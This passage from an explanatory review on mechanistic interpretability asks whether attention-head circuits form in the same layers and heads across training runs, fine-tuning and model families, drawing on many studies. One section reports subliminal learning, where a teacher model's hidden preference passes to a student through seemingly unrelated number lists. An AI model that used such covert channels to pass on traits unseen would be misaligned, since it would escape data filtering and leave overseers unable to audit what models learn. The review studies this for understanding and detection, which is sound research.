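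| 1 and 3 | p₁, m₁₃, r₃ | larger m₁₂ |
| 2 and 3 | p₂, m₂₃, r₃ | large m₂₃ |

The circuit in layers 2 and 3 is more likely to form if its own weights start out large. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 is more likely to form if m₁₂ starts out large, even though it doesn't use m₁₂, probably because it shares p₁ with the circuit in layers 1 and 2. A large m₁₂ makes the marks from layer 1 useful, so training strengthens p₁, and layer 3 can then use those marks too.

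The circuit in layers 2 and 3 conflicts with both of the others because it needs the same heads for different purposes. This may explain why the circuit in layers 1 and 2 needs a large m₂₃, another weight it doesn't use. Musat and colleagues suggest that a large m₂₃ strengthens the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which holds back the one in layers 1 and 3 and so removes a competitor to the circuit in layers 1 and 2. They say the training curves of 12 runs appear to support this account.

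The boundaries between the regions of starting weights that lead to each circuit fit the same explanation. The region for the circuit in layers 2 and 3 has a very sharp boundary with each of the other two, so a tiny change in the starting weights can move the whole circuit to different layers. The boundary between the other two regions is more gradual because their circuits can develop together.

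A circuit that forms early can also slow down its competitors by reducing the error that remains. The paper calculates this effect for a two-layer model that can either memorize common pairs of tokens or form an induction circuit. Memorization comes first. The gradient that builds the induction circuit then shrinks to a fraction of its former size:

fraction = f + (1 − f) × v

Here f is the share of cases with rare tokens, which the model cannot memorize, and v is the share of the remaining cases in which a common token has an unusual partner. If both are 10 percent, the induction circuit receives 19 percent of its original gradient. Two induction circuits solve the same cases, so once one works perfectly, building the other would not reduce the error any further.

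The three-layer experiment is much simpler than ordinary training. The model had no MLP layers, the researchers fixed how each head writes to the residual stream, and after every step they removed any change outside the seven strengths. In a normal model, every possible circuit starts with some random strength, and there are far too many starting values to map which circuit forms from each combination. The result shows that starting weights can determine which layers a circuit forms in, but it doesn't provide a way to predict those layers in a language model.

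Musat and colleagues also trained two five-layer models, without limiting training to a few strengths, on a task that requires two lookups in a row. The main steps of the circuit were in layers 1, 3 and 4 in one model and layers 1, 2 and 3 in the other. Both models attended to the previous token in layer 1.

### Heads that learn the same job at different speeds

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied competition within a layer in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* They trained a two-layer transformer with eight heads in the second layer. In each example, the model saw two handwritten characters with their labels, then a third character from one of the same two classes, which it had to label. The labels changed at random between examples, so the model could not memorize them and had to look back at the earlier labels, as an induction circuit does.

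All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree, but head 3 formed first and became the strongest. To test whether it had an advantage from the start, the researchers retrained the network from the same starting weights once for each second-layer head, with the other heads in that layer switched off. Every head could learn the task alone, but head 3 learned it fastest. The researchers suggest that the heads may be racing to reduce the error.

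This supports the idea that head 3 became the strongest because of its starting weights, but the evidence comes from one set of starting weights. With eight heads, the fastest would also be the strongest by chance one time in eight. The other heads did not form in the same order in the full network as when trained alone. Head 1 formed second in the full network but was the third slowest when trained alone. Singh and colleagues think the presence of head 3 may have helped it.

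A head's advantage may also depend on how well its starting weights fit those of the first layer. Three heads in that layer attended to the previous token, and the researchers found that their connections to the induction heads were many-to-many. If this fit does matter, it would be hard to identify the eventual winner by examining each head's starting weights separately.

### Runs that share their starting weights

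If starting weights determined everything, two runs with the same ones would end up with the same circuits even if they processed the data in different orders. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) tests a version of this idea on image classifiers. Frankle and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Train a network for k steps and make two copies of it.
2. Finish training the copies with different random data orders.
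3. Measure the barrier between the copies by averaging their weights, as in the renumbering experiments but without renumbering anything.

If there is almost no barrier, the copies are linearly connected. The researchers repeated the test for different values of k to find out how much training the copies must share.

| Network | Images | Shared training needed |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | handwritten digits | none |
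| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

In all but the smallest network, the random order of the data early in training could send copies with the same starting weights to solutions with a barrier between them. After a small or moderate part of training, the order no longer had a large enough effect to do this.

The absence of a barrier suggests that matching units do similar jobs, but it isn't proof. Consider a network with two units, each of which multiplies the input x by an input weight a and an output weight b:

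output = b₁a₁x + b₂a₂x

Suppose one copy has a₁ = b₁ = 1 and zero weights in unit 2, while the other has a₂ = b₂ = 1 and zero weights in unit 1. Halfway between the copies, all four weights are 0.5, and the output is 0.25x + 0.25x = 0.5x. This is half the correct output, x, so there is a barrier between the copies.

Now suppose both input weights are 1 in both copies, but the first copy uses only the output of unit 1 and the second uses only the output of unit 2. The average gives 0.5x + 0.5x = x, which is correct, so there is no barrier even though the copies use different units. If many heads compute similar things, as in the network that Singh and colleagues studied, a role could move between them in this way.

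A barrier does not show that a circuit has moved either, because differences in a few units could cause the barrier while most circuits stay in place. Frankle and colleagues measured the error of whole networks, so researchers would still have to find the circuit in both copies to know whether its location was the same.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models that share their starting weights can also pass traits to one another through output that has no apparent connection to those traits. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the standard experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They remove any output that contains anything else and train a student model on what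 remains. The student is then more likely to say cats when asked for its favorite animal.

Cloud, Le and colleagues found this when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when their base models had independent starting weights. In most of these experiments, the shared starting point is a fully pretrained model, so teacher and student have far more in common than their original random weights.

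A small example shows why a shared start can matter. Suppose a trait depends on one weight, w₁, while an unrelated output is w₁ + w₂. The teacher learns the trait by raising w₁ by 2, which also raises the unrelated output by 2. A student with the same starting weights is trained only to match the teacher's unrelated output. Gradient descent changes both weights equally, so each rises by 1, and the student acquires half of the trait without any example of it.

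In a network with several layers, each weight's effect depends on the other weights. In a student with different starting weights, an output unrelated to the trait might therefore behave like w₂ − w₁. To raise that output by 2, gradient descent would raise w₂ by 1 and lower w₁ by 1, which would weaken the trait.

The general argument uses J, a matrix that gives the effect of each weight on the unrelated outputs. If training changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ, its outputs changed by about JΔ. A student that starts from the same weights and minimizes the squared difference from these outputs takes a first step in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is:

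Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

This cannot be negative, so the first step never moves the student away from the teacher. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so this is no longer guaranteed. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) makes a similar calculation for two outputs that share the same hidden layers.

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, trained small teacher and student networks with ten outputs for digits and some extra outputs. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, but it then recognized digits well above chance. This happened only when the two networks had the same starting weights.

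*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to have the same internal structures for turning a preference into a change in the numbers, and that two networks must start out very similar to develop the same ones. If this were generally true, subliminal learning would be a useful sign that two models share the relevant circuits.

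Newer results show that transfer can also occur without shared starting weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the starting weights and training data separately, using versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters and versions of OLMo with about a billion. The table gives the percentage of students that ended up preferring the target animal more strongly than any comparison student whose teacher had no such preference. It also gives the median gain for those students only, in percentage points.

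| What teacher and student shared | Pythia | Median gain | OLMo | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Training data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

("Training data" means the order of the data for Pythia and the text collection for OLMo.)

Transfer was strongest between copies of the same trained model. Shared starting weights gave a clear advantage in Pythia but not in OLMo. When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, even copies of the same model had no consistent advantage. Some of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models required long training that made the student worse at predicting text.

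Tang and colleagues also found that some of the released PolyPythias models, which were meant to differ from the original only in their starting weights, had the same starting weights as the original, so they retrained two models to make the comparison. Anyone who used the released versions to isolate the effect of starting weights would need to recheck their results.

Transfer can cross between models partly because the numbers contain simple statistical information. Tang and colleagues generated new lists that kept only how often the teacher began its answer with each number. These lists preserved 40 to 92 percent of the transfer between copies of the same Pythia model, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. Madl suggests that preferences involving a single word can also transfer through the relations between words in the matrix that produces the output. These relations are similar in independently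 trained models.

Swapping the teacher and student could also greatly change the strength of transfer, even between models of the same size and architecture. Similarity alone cannot explain this, because the distance between two models' weights is the same in both directions.

More complex abilities may depend more on a shared base model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model that had learned to count letters answered unrelated questions, and another copy of Qwen got better at counting letters after training on those answers. A Nemotron model trained the same way showed no clear gain. Its accuracy was 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent when the model that wrote the answers had not learned to count letters. This result covers only one pair of model families, but it fits the view that independently trained models may store a skill in incompatible ways.

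Subliminal learning is therefore weak evidence that two models have the same circuits in the same places, because transfer between them may rely on word relations or number frequencies that many models share.

### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, so the circuits already have locations. Developers may adjust all the weights or use LoRA, which freezes them and trains small additions. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested whether a circuit stays in place during fine-tuning. They studied how Llama-7B tracks which object is in which of seven boxes. After a list such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", the model has to complete "Box F contains the".

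They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups:

1. At the earlier mention of the box, heads collect information about its position in the list.
2. At the mention of the box in the question, other heads pick up this information.
3. A small group moves it to the last token.
4. The final group uses it to attend to the right object and copies the answer.

They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, replacing the output of all other heads with its average.

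| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, original 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same size had an accuracy of 1 percent or less, so the original locations still mattered. The groups of heads also kept their roles. When Prakash and colleagues copied activity from the circuit of a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B, Llama got better at the task. The models must also use similar directions in the residual stream. We would not expect this if they had been trained separately from different starting weights.

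In the two models trained on arithmetic, fine-tuning strengthened the original circuit and extended it to about a hundred other heads. When the researchers searched for the circuit again in these models, they found 175 heads, including roughly all of the original 72. A random selection of 175 of Llama-7B's 1,024 heads would include only about 12 of those 72. The models' accuracy rose by 16 points, but the original heads alone improved by only 6 or 7. Someone who checked only those heads would have found a working circuit but missed more than half of the improvement.

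Longer training can move a function away from its old location. In OLMoE, for example, early induction heads lost their function during pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning usually involves much less training, which helps explain why the box-tracking circuit survived it.

Fine-tuning can also add behavior in places that have little to do with an existing circuit for the task. Nief and colleagues used LoRA to give a Qwen model an animal preference through subliminal learning, then switched the LoRA updates on and off in different parts of the network. Most of the effect came from updates to MLP layers in the first half of the model, and only at the word "Qwen" in the default system prompt. Switching on the updates everywhere else had very little effect.

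They concluded that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, because it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues later produced it in Pythia by training all the weights, so it doesn't depend on LoRA in every model. In Qwen, it did depend strongly on the standard instruction. One student that had learned a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50 percent of its answers with that instruction but in only 13 percent without it, compared with 9 percent before training.

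## What repeated training runs of transformers show

Researchers rarely train a transformer a second time to see whether its circuits form in the same places. In *Position* (2026), Biderman, Khan and colleagues point out that someone who finds a circuit in GPT-2 small usually doesn't know whether it also exists in a run with a different seed. The few studies that have retrained transformers used small ones, with at most 410 million parameters.

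### Previous-token heads in the Pythia runs

Trott used the PolyPythias models, with nine runs at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. He gave each model ten English stories and measured how much attention each head paid to the preceding token:

previous-token score = average of A(i, i − 1) over all tokens i after the first

Here A(i, j) is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j, so a perfect previous-token head scores 1. He took the highest score of any head in the model at each of 16 checkpoints.

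At every model size, this score began to rise around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve that depended only on the training step accounted for 95 percent of the variation across all runs. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher scores.

The timing is only approximate, because early Pythia checkpoints are at steps 256, 512 and 1,000. A head that formed at step 520 and one that formed at step 990 would both first appear at step 1,000. Trott also reports an average correlation of 0.99 between the curves of same-sized runs and 0.95 between those of different sizes, but any two curves that start low, rise and level off will correlate strongly.

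The heads' positions varied more than their timing. In the smallest model, which has six layers of four heads, the strongest previous-token heads tended to be in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, there was only some sign of a peak in the middle layers. When Trott divided each head's score by its attention to the current token, he found the same pattern in timing but not in position.

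Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied a different function in the same nine runs of the smallest model. They looked for heads that help interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", by measuring attention from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. The head with the most such attention was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. In every run, this attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

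The exact layer is unpredictable, but it is far from random. If each run's layer were chosen at random from the six, the chance of all nine landing in the same two neighboring layers would be at most 0.03 percent. If the runs split five to four between those layers, a randomly chosen pair of runs has the same layer 44 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent by chance.

The two studies may have found the same heads. In the original test sentences, the clarifying word always comes right before the ambiguous one, so a previous-token head would score well. Rivière and Trott checked this in the main release of the model with phrases like "friendly sort of lamb". One of their two candidate heads still attended to "friendly", but the other, which had scored higher on the original sentences, attended mainly to "of".

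They also tested whether the main release depends on these heads. They compared the model's representations of each word in pairs of sentences with people's ratings of how related the two meanings were. Relative to the intact model, ablating the candidate heads reduced the fit to these ratings by about 21 percentage points more than ablating two other heads in the same layer did. In the 410-million-parameter model, ablating its candidates had an effect about 30 times smaller. They did not repeat the ablations or the "sort of" test in the nine other runs, so for those runs we know where the heads attend but not what they contribute.

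It is also unclear why the heads appeared in different layers in different runs. Rivière and Trott describe the runs as training on the same sequence of tokens, but the PolyPythias seeds changed both the starting weights and the composition of the batches, so either could be the cause.

Van der Wal and colleagues, who trained these runs, compared their performance on language tasks. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to test what linguistic information the models' internal activations contained. They found that training dynamics were highly consistent across seeds and model sizes, except in a few outlier runs. Probes can show that two runs contain the same information, but not which attention heads produced it.

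### Matching heads across 1,210 runs

Bali and colleagues compared attention heads in a much larger set of models. They trained two versions of GPT-2 small five times each and 24 smaller configurations 50 times each. The smaller configurations had two, four or eight layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs. Half of all the configurations used a different optimizer from the other half.

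They scored each head in one chosen run by how well it could be matched in the others:

similarity of two heads = average over prompts of cos(A, B)

stability of a head = average over the other runs of its highest similarity to any head in the same layer

A and B are the two heads' attention patterns on a prompt, each written as a list of numbers. The cosine is 1 if the patterns are identical and 0 if no token attends to any of the same tokens in both patterns.

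Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and each head puts all its attention on a single token. (The heads are invented.)

| | Token 1 attends to | Token 2 attends to | Token 3 attends to | Similarity to run 1, head 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, head 5 | token 1 | token 1 | token 2 | – |
| Run 2, head 1 | token 1 | token 1 | token 1 | 0.67 |
| Run 2, head 6 | token 1 | token 1 | token 2 | 1.00 |

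Head 5 attends to the previous token wherever there is one. Its best match in run 2 is head 6, with a similarity of 1, and the different head numbers don't affect the score. If a third run had only heads like run 2's head 1, the highest similarity there would be 0.67, and head 5's stability would be the average of the two similarities, or 0.83.

In the model with eight layers, eight heads per layer and MLPs, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose toward the output. The least stable layer in the 8- and 12-layer models was usually 40% to 80% of the way through the network. Deeper models had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers.

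Bali and colleagues then let each head match any head in the other run, whatever its layer. The wider search raised the scores only slightly, and most of the best matches were still in the same layer. For heads in the middle layers, though, a considerable share of the best matches were in neighboring layers. This fits the Pythia results, where a head could form in either of two adjacent layers.

### How much generic attention patterns add to the score

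The researchers do not report how well unrelated heads would match, so it is hard to know whether 0.70 is high or low. In the example above, two heads with different functions still have a similarity of 0.67, because the first token can attend only to itself and is also the token before token 2.

This overlap matters less on longer prompts. In a prompt of n tokens, the similarity between a previous-token head and a head that always attends to the first token is 2/n. The similarity between a previous-token head and a head that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far is √(H/n), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

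| Two heads with different patterns | Similarity, 5 tokens | Similarity, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token; first token | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Previous token; even attention | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Both put 90% on the first token and the rest on different tokens where possible | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The last pair is the most worrying because many transformers have heads that attend mostly to the first token. Two such heads look almost identical by this measure, even if the other 10 percent of their attention serves unrelated purposes.

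Stability also fell sharply when Bali and colleagues lengthened their prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens. That may be part of the reason, but the first two rows of the table show that the similarity of unrelated heads can fall too.

Generic patterns may also explain some of the dip at middle depth. Within a single model, heads in the same early or late layer were more alike than heads in the same middle layer. A head in layer 1 would therefore score well against many heads in another run, while a head in layer 5 has a more distinctive pattern and needs a closer match.

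A better test would compare each head's best match in another run with its best match among the other heads in its own layer. If the best match scores 0.70 in the other run but only 0.40 within the layer, something close to the head's particular role has probably formed again. If both scores are 0.70, the match doesn't show whether that role formed again.

The score also lets several heads in one run match the same head in another. If one run has six previous-token heads in a layer and another has only one, all six can match it perfectly. High stability therefore does not mean that two runs use the same number of heads for a function.

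### Weight decay and the residual stream

Bali and colleagues trained half of their configurations with Adam and half with AdamW, which also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all models without MLPs. It made little difference in the shallow models with MLPs. The choice of optimizer barely changed how well the models predicted text.

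They suggest that large weights make heads less stable, because layers with larger query weights tended to have lower stability. The correlations were −0.51 and −0.82 in the 12-layer models and ranged from −0.03 to −0.84 in the 8-layer models. The results for two-layer models are uninformative, since a correlation computed from two points is always 1 or −1.

The higher scores may have another cause. Smaller query weights shrink the differences between attention scores, so heads spread their attention more evenly, and evenly spread patterns resemble one another whatever the heads do. AdamW may make roles more consistent between runs, but confirming this would require a comparison with unrelated heads from the same AdamW models.

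The researchers also compared the residual stream between runs, using centered kernel alignment (CKA). This measures whether two models treat the same inputs as similar to one another, much like the comparisons of representational geometry in brains. For each model, one calculates the similarity between every pair of inputs and puts the results in a table, then centers the table so that its rows and columns average zero. If K and L are the tables for the two models:

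CKA = (sum of K × L over matching entries) / (‖K‖ × ‖L‖)

In the simplest version of CKA, the similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their activations. Suppose three inputs produce the activations (2, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, 0) in one model and (0, 2), (0, −1) and (0, −1) in another. Both models separate the first input from the other two in the same way, though along different coordinates, so their CKA is 1. A third model with the activations (−1, 0), (−1, 0) and (2, 0) separates the last input instead, and its CKA with either of the others is 0.25. Rotating a model's activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change its CKA with another model.

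Bali and colleagues used a version of CKA in which similarity depends on the distance between activations, and consistently found higher scores for the residual stream than for the attention heads. That would help explain how runs with different heads produce similar text. But CKA and the best-match score are on different scales, so a residual stream with a CKA of 0.9 is not necessarily more reproducible than a head with a best-match score of 0.7.

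They also ablated each head in one run of each configuration. In later layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more for predicting text, although the correlations within each layer were small and noisy.

### One retrieval task and six sets of heads

For *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model six times, then switched off heads in one run at the positions of heads selected from another. This tests what the heads contribute as well as where they attend. The model has eight layers with 16 attention heads each. It was trained on simple children's stories mixed with a retrieval task, in which it had to recall a secret code word from earlier in a passage after intervening text.

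To find the heads involved, Xu tracked how much each head's output varied between examples, using the participation ratio:

participation ratio = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the output along its i-th main direction, measured by squared size. The ratio is 1 if all the output lies along one direction and 4 if it is spread equally over four. It is low for a head that always attends to the same place and high for a head that retrieves a different code word in each example. In one run, the ratio of four heads rose from about 2 to over 20 between steps 400 and 1,000, as the model learned the task.

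All six runs learned the task, but this method selected a different set of heads in each. Layer and head numbers start at 0, so layer 7 is the last.

| Run | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s42 | 3, 6, 14, 15 | – | – | – |
| s271 | – | – | 1, 10 | 9, 15 |
| s149 | – | – | 2, 5, 6, 7 | 13 |
| s256 | – | 10 | 2, 4 | 6, 13 |
| s123 | – | 5 | 5, 11 | 2, 4, 13 |
| s314 | – | 7, 14, 15 | – | 0, 5 |

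The number of selected heads ranged only from four to six. Five of the six runs used the last three layers, and all five used layer 7. Head 13 of layer 7 appeared in three runs, but this is weak evidence that the head's number matters, because with this many heads selected from the layer, some head would appear in at least three of the five runs by chance up to 24 percent of the time.

Run s42 is the exception, with all four of its heads in the first layer. An induction circuit needs two layers, so it could not work there. But the code words came from a fixed list of 512, so a head in the first layer could learn to attend to any word on the list. At the point where the model had to answer, the four heads did attend to the code word far more than to other tokens.

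This shortcut would also fit the runs' different accuracies on harder examples, which had longer gaps and distracting words. Run s271 reached 0.66 and run s42 only 0.33.

The ablations compare these two runs in detail. The figures are accuracies on the ordinary retrieval task.

| Heads switched off | Run s42, step 4,000 | Run s271, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| The four from s42, in layer 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
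| The four from s271, in layers 6 and 7 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| Random heads in layers 6 and 7 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

Run s42 did not need the heads that Xu had identified in s271. Later in training, switching off all 32 heads in layers 6 and 7 lowered s42's accuracy only from 0.995 to 0.94.

In s271, however, the layer-0 heads from s42 mattered at least as much as the heads Xu had selected for that run. This result contradicts a figure caption in the paper that describes the circuits of other runs as having no effect. It also suggests that the participation ratio missed part of the circuit in s271.

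Xu concludes that both runs use heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 of layer 0 for retrieval. If each run's four heads were picked at random from the layer's 16, the two sets would match only once in 1,820 cases. Perhaps s271 instead depends on layer 0 more generally, and switching off any four of the layer's heads would do similar damage. Switching off a random four would test this, but the published results for s271 include random controls only for layers 6 and 7.

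The runs may also have differed in more than their seeds. Xu describes the training settings as identical but gives a value for Adam's β₂ (0.95) only for s42. This setting controls how quickly the optimizer discounts older gradients. If the other five runs used a different value, the difference may have contributed to the unusual location in s42.

### Other checkpoints and model sizes

Earlier evidence came mostly from comparing models of different sizes. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits at 154 checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four simple tasks, including the one about John and Mary going to the store. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80 percent of the model's performance.

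Similar types of attention head appeared after similar amounts of training text in models of different sizes. Induction heads formed in most models soon after 2 billion tokens. The heads that copy the correct name into the answer formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Individual heads later gained or lost these roles, but the overall algorithm for choosing the name stayed the same. Larger models tended to have larger circuits.

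Tigges and colleagues used one run of each size, so they could not measure how much the location varies between runs of the same model. Their results show that the same type of head can help in one model and hurt in another. GPT-2 small has heads that lower the probability of names already in the text, and in the task about John and Mary they lower the probability of the right answer. In Pythia, similar heads mainly lower the probability of the wrong name, which helps.

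Xu also found previous-token and induction heads in several larger pretrained models. The table gives each head's layer, counting the first layer as 1.

| Model | Layers | Strongest previous-token head | Relative depth | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 124M | 12 | layer 7 | 0.58 | layers 8 and 9 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | layer 4 | 0.33 | layers 6 and 9 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | layer 4 | 0.25 | layers 5 and 8 |
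| OLMo 1B | 16 | layer 12 | 0.75 | layers 3, 5 and 13 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 16 | layer 9 | 0.56 | layers 6, 8, 10 and 13 |

The strongest previous-token head can be a quarter or three quarters of the way through the network. In OLMo, it comes after the two heads that perform nearly all of the induction, so those two must rely on weaker previous-token heads in the first two layers. The strongest head of a given type is therefore not always part of the circuit being studied.

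The relation between the two types of head was more consistent than their depth. When Xu ablated the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads in each of the three larger models, accuracy on an induction test fell from between 1 and 5 percent to between 0 and 0.3 percent. The starting accuracy was low because the test used random tokens and counted only the model's top prediction. Each model is a single run, and the models also differ in size, design or training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the seed.

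A circuit can stay in the same place when training continues on similar data. After training the 124-million-parameter model on one collection of English web text, its developer trained it on another such collection for 8,000 steps. The same five heads met Xu's threshold for induction before and after this additional training, though the change in data was fairly mild.

### One algorithm in three model families

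Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced a more complicated task in models from three developers. The prompt lists sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" after every compliment and "bar" after every complaint, and ends with a new sentence for the model to label. The models solve it as follows:

1. Heads in the middle layers record at each label what kind of sentence came before it.
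2. At the end of the prompt, later heads called readers look for labels that followed the same kind of sentence as the new one, and copy those labels.
3. A signal that some label has appeared more than once makes the readers more likely to attend to the labels. Without it, they attend mostly to the first token and copy nothing useful.
4. A further group of heads lowers the probability of the most recent label, which the readers would otherwise favor.

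This resembles an induction circuit that matches kinds of sentence instead of tokens. Its main steps occur in all three models, but their locations and how the heads divide the work vary. Layer numbers below start at 0.

| | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 36 | 36 | 28 |
| Layers with readers | 21 to 29 | 21 to 29 | 14 to 27 |
| Effect of changing the example sentences that passes through 20 readers | about 60% | all of it | about half |
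| Later attention heads pass on the readers' output | yes | yes | no sign of this |
| Heads that represent the kind of the new sentence | two heads do 40% of the work | spread over many | spread over many |

The readers are between 61% and 83% of the way through the network in Qwen and SmolLM3, and between 54% and 100% in Llama. They are all in the second half of the network, but that still leaves hundreds of heads to search in each model.

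Gao and Gao used a fairly lenient standard for counting a step as the same across models. An intervention had to have a clear effect compared with a control, and in the same direction in each model, but the size of the effect could differ by up to a factor of three. Some differences between the models were large. For example, when no label in the prompt had repeated, Llama still answered with a label 67 percent of the time and Qwen only 10 percent.

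A list of important heads would also be a poor way to compare these models. Ablating the 20 strongest readers in Qwen reduced its preference for the right label by 0.74 nats on average, while ablating 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. No single reader accounted for more than 0.09 nats. In a second run, the same overall effect could be divided differently among about ninety readers with little change in the answer.

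Training data can determine whether part of the mechanism forms. Gao and Gao trained a four-layer model on a simplified version of the task, with three seeds for each of two kinds of data. All six runs learned to store information at the labels and read it from there, with one or two readers in the last layer. None developed the signal for repeated labels. Gao and Gao then changed the data so that the answer was predictable only if a label had repeated. Four of five runs learned this version, and all four developed the signal.

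### The same head numbers in different Qwen models

Independently trained models should agree on head numbers only by chance. Gao and Gao found a clear exception when they compared four sizes of Qwen3. The two larger models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, have 36 layers each. Their five strongest readers are the same:

- layer 24, heads 22, 29 and 30
- layer 28, head 0
- layer 29, head 11

They also have the same five strongest heads for suppressing a label. The two smaller models, which have 28 layers, share their two strongest suppressing heads and nine reader positions.

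Each of these layers in the larger models has 32 heads. Even if the strongest readers had to be in the same layers in both models, five independently assigned head numbers would all match only about once in five million cases.

Gao and Gao say they cannot tell whether the cause is the starting weights, the order of the data or something about the task. The data order and the task are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the heads in a layer are interchangeable. That leaves related starting weights, or some difference between the heads in the architecture or software. For example, the developers might have started one model from another's weights, although the study has no direct evidence of this.

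Two models from one developer may have the same circuits, even in the same numbered attention heads, because they share a training history. This is a reason to find out how models are related before treating agreement between them as independent evidence.

### What recurs at each level of detail

| Level | What recurs | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Gao and Gao found the same main steps in three model families. | Training data can determine whether a part forms, such as the signal for repeated labels. |
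| Time of formation | In Trott's runs, previous-token heads formed at around step 1,000. | They formed slightly earlier in larger models. |
| Order of steps | In the larger models that Xu tested, induction depended on previous-token heads. | The number of layers between the two steps differs. |
| Layer, same architecture | Most of the best matches that Bali and colleagues found were in the same layer. | Middle-layer heads often match a neighboring layer. One of Xu's runs used layer 0 where the others used layers 5 to 7. |
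| Relative depth, different models | The readers that Gao and Gao found were in the second half of each network. | The strongest previous-token head was anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75 of the way through. |
| Number of heads | Xu selected four to six heads in each of six runs. | Tigges and colleagues found larger circuits in larger models. |
| Head number | Some Qwen3 models share the numbers of their strongest heads, for unknown reasons. | Xu's six runs overlapped about as much as one would expect by chance. |

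## What models share when their components differ

Xu's six runs used different heads to retrieve code words. If those heads work the same way, the runs differ only in where the mechanism formed. But if run s42 relied on a shortcut, it computed something different from the others. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities by head numbers alone, so they also have to compare what the models represent and how they reach their answers.

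*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) separates several levels at which models can agree, much as the neuroscientist David Marr did for brains. Three of these levels matter here.

| Level | Two models match if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | their activations distinguish the same inputs | both record each word's position in the text |
| Algorithm | they reach the answer by the same steps | both sort a list by swapping neighbors |
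| Components | individual neurons or heads do the same job | both have a neuron that responds only to French |

A match at one level doesn't guarantee a match at another. For example, two models could represent the same list of numbers but sort it by different methods.

### Networks that combine permutations

The most detailed evidence about algorithms comes from small networks trained on tasks that mathematicians fully understand. Chughtai and colleagues focused on the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Their networks combine two rearrangements by multiplying matrices from one or more families.

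The simplest useful family assigns each rearrangement a single number, −1 if it is made of an odd number of swaps and +1 otherwise. If a and b are both assigned −1, the product of their numbers is +1, so the answer must be one of the 60 rearrangements made of an even number of swaps. This family can't narrow it down further.

The "standard" family has a different 4 × 4 matrix for each of the 120 rearrangements. To score a candidate answer c, the network multiplies the matrices for a, b and the reverse of c, then adds up the diagonal of the result. The sum is one less than the number of objects that end up where they started, so it is 4 for the right answer and at most 2 for any other.

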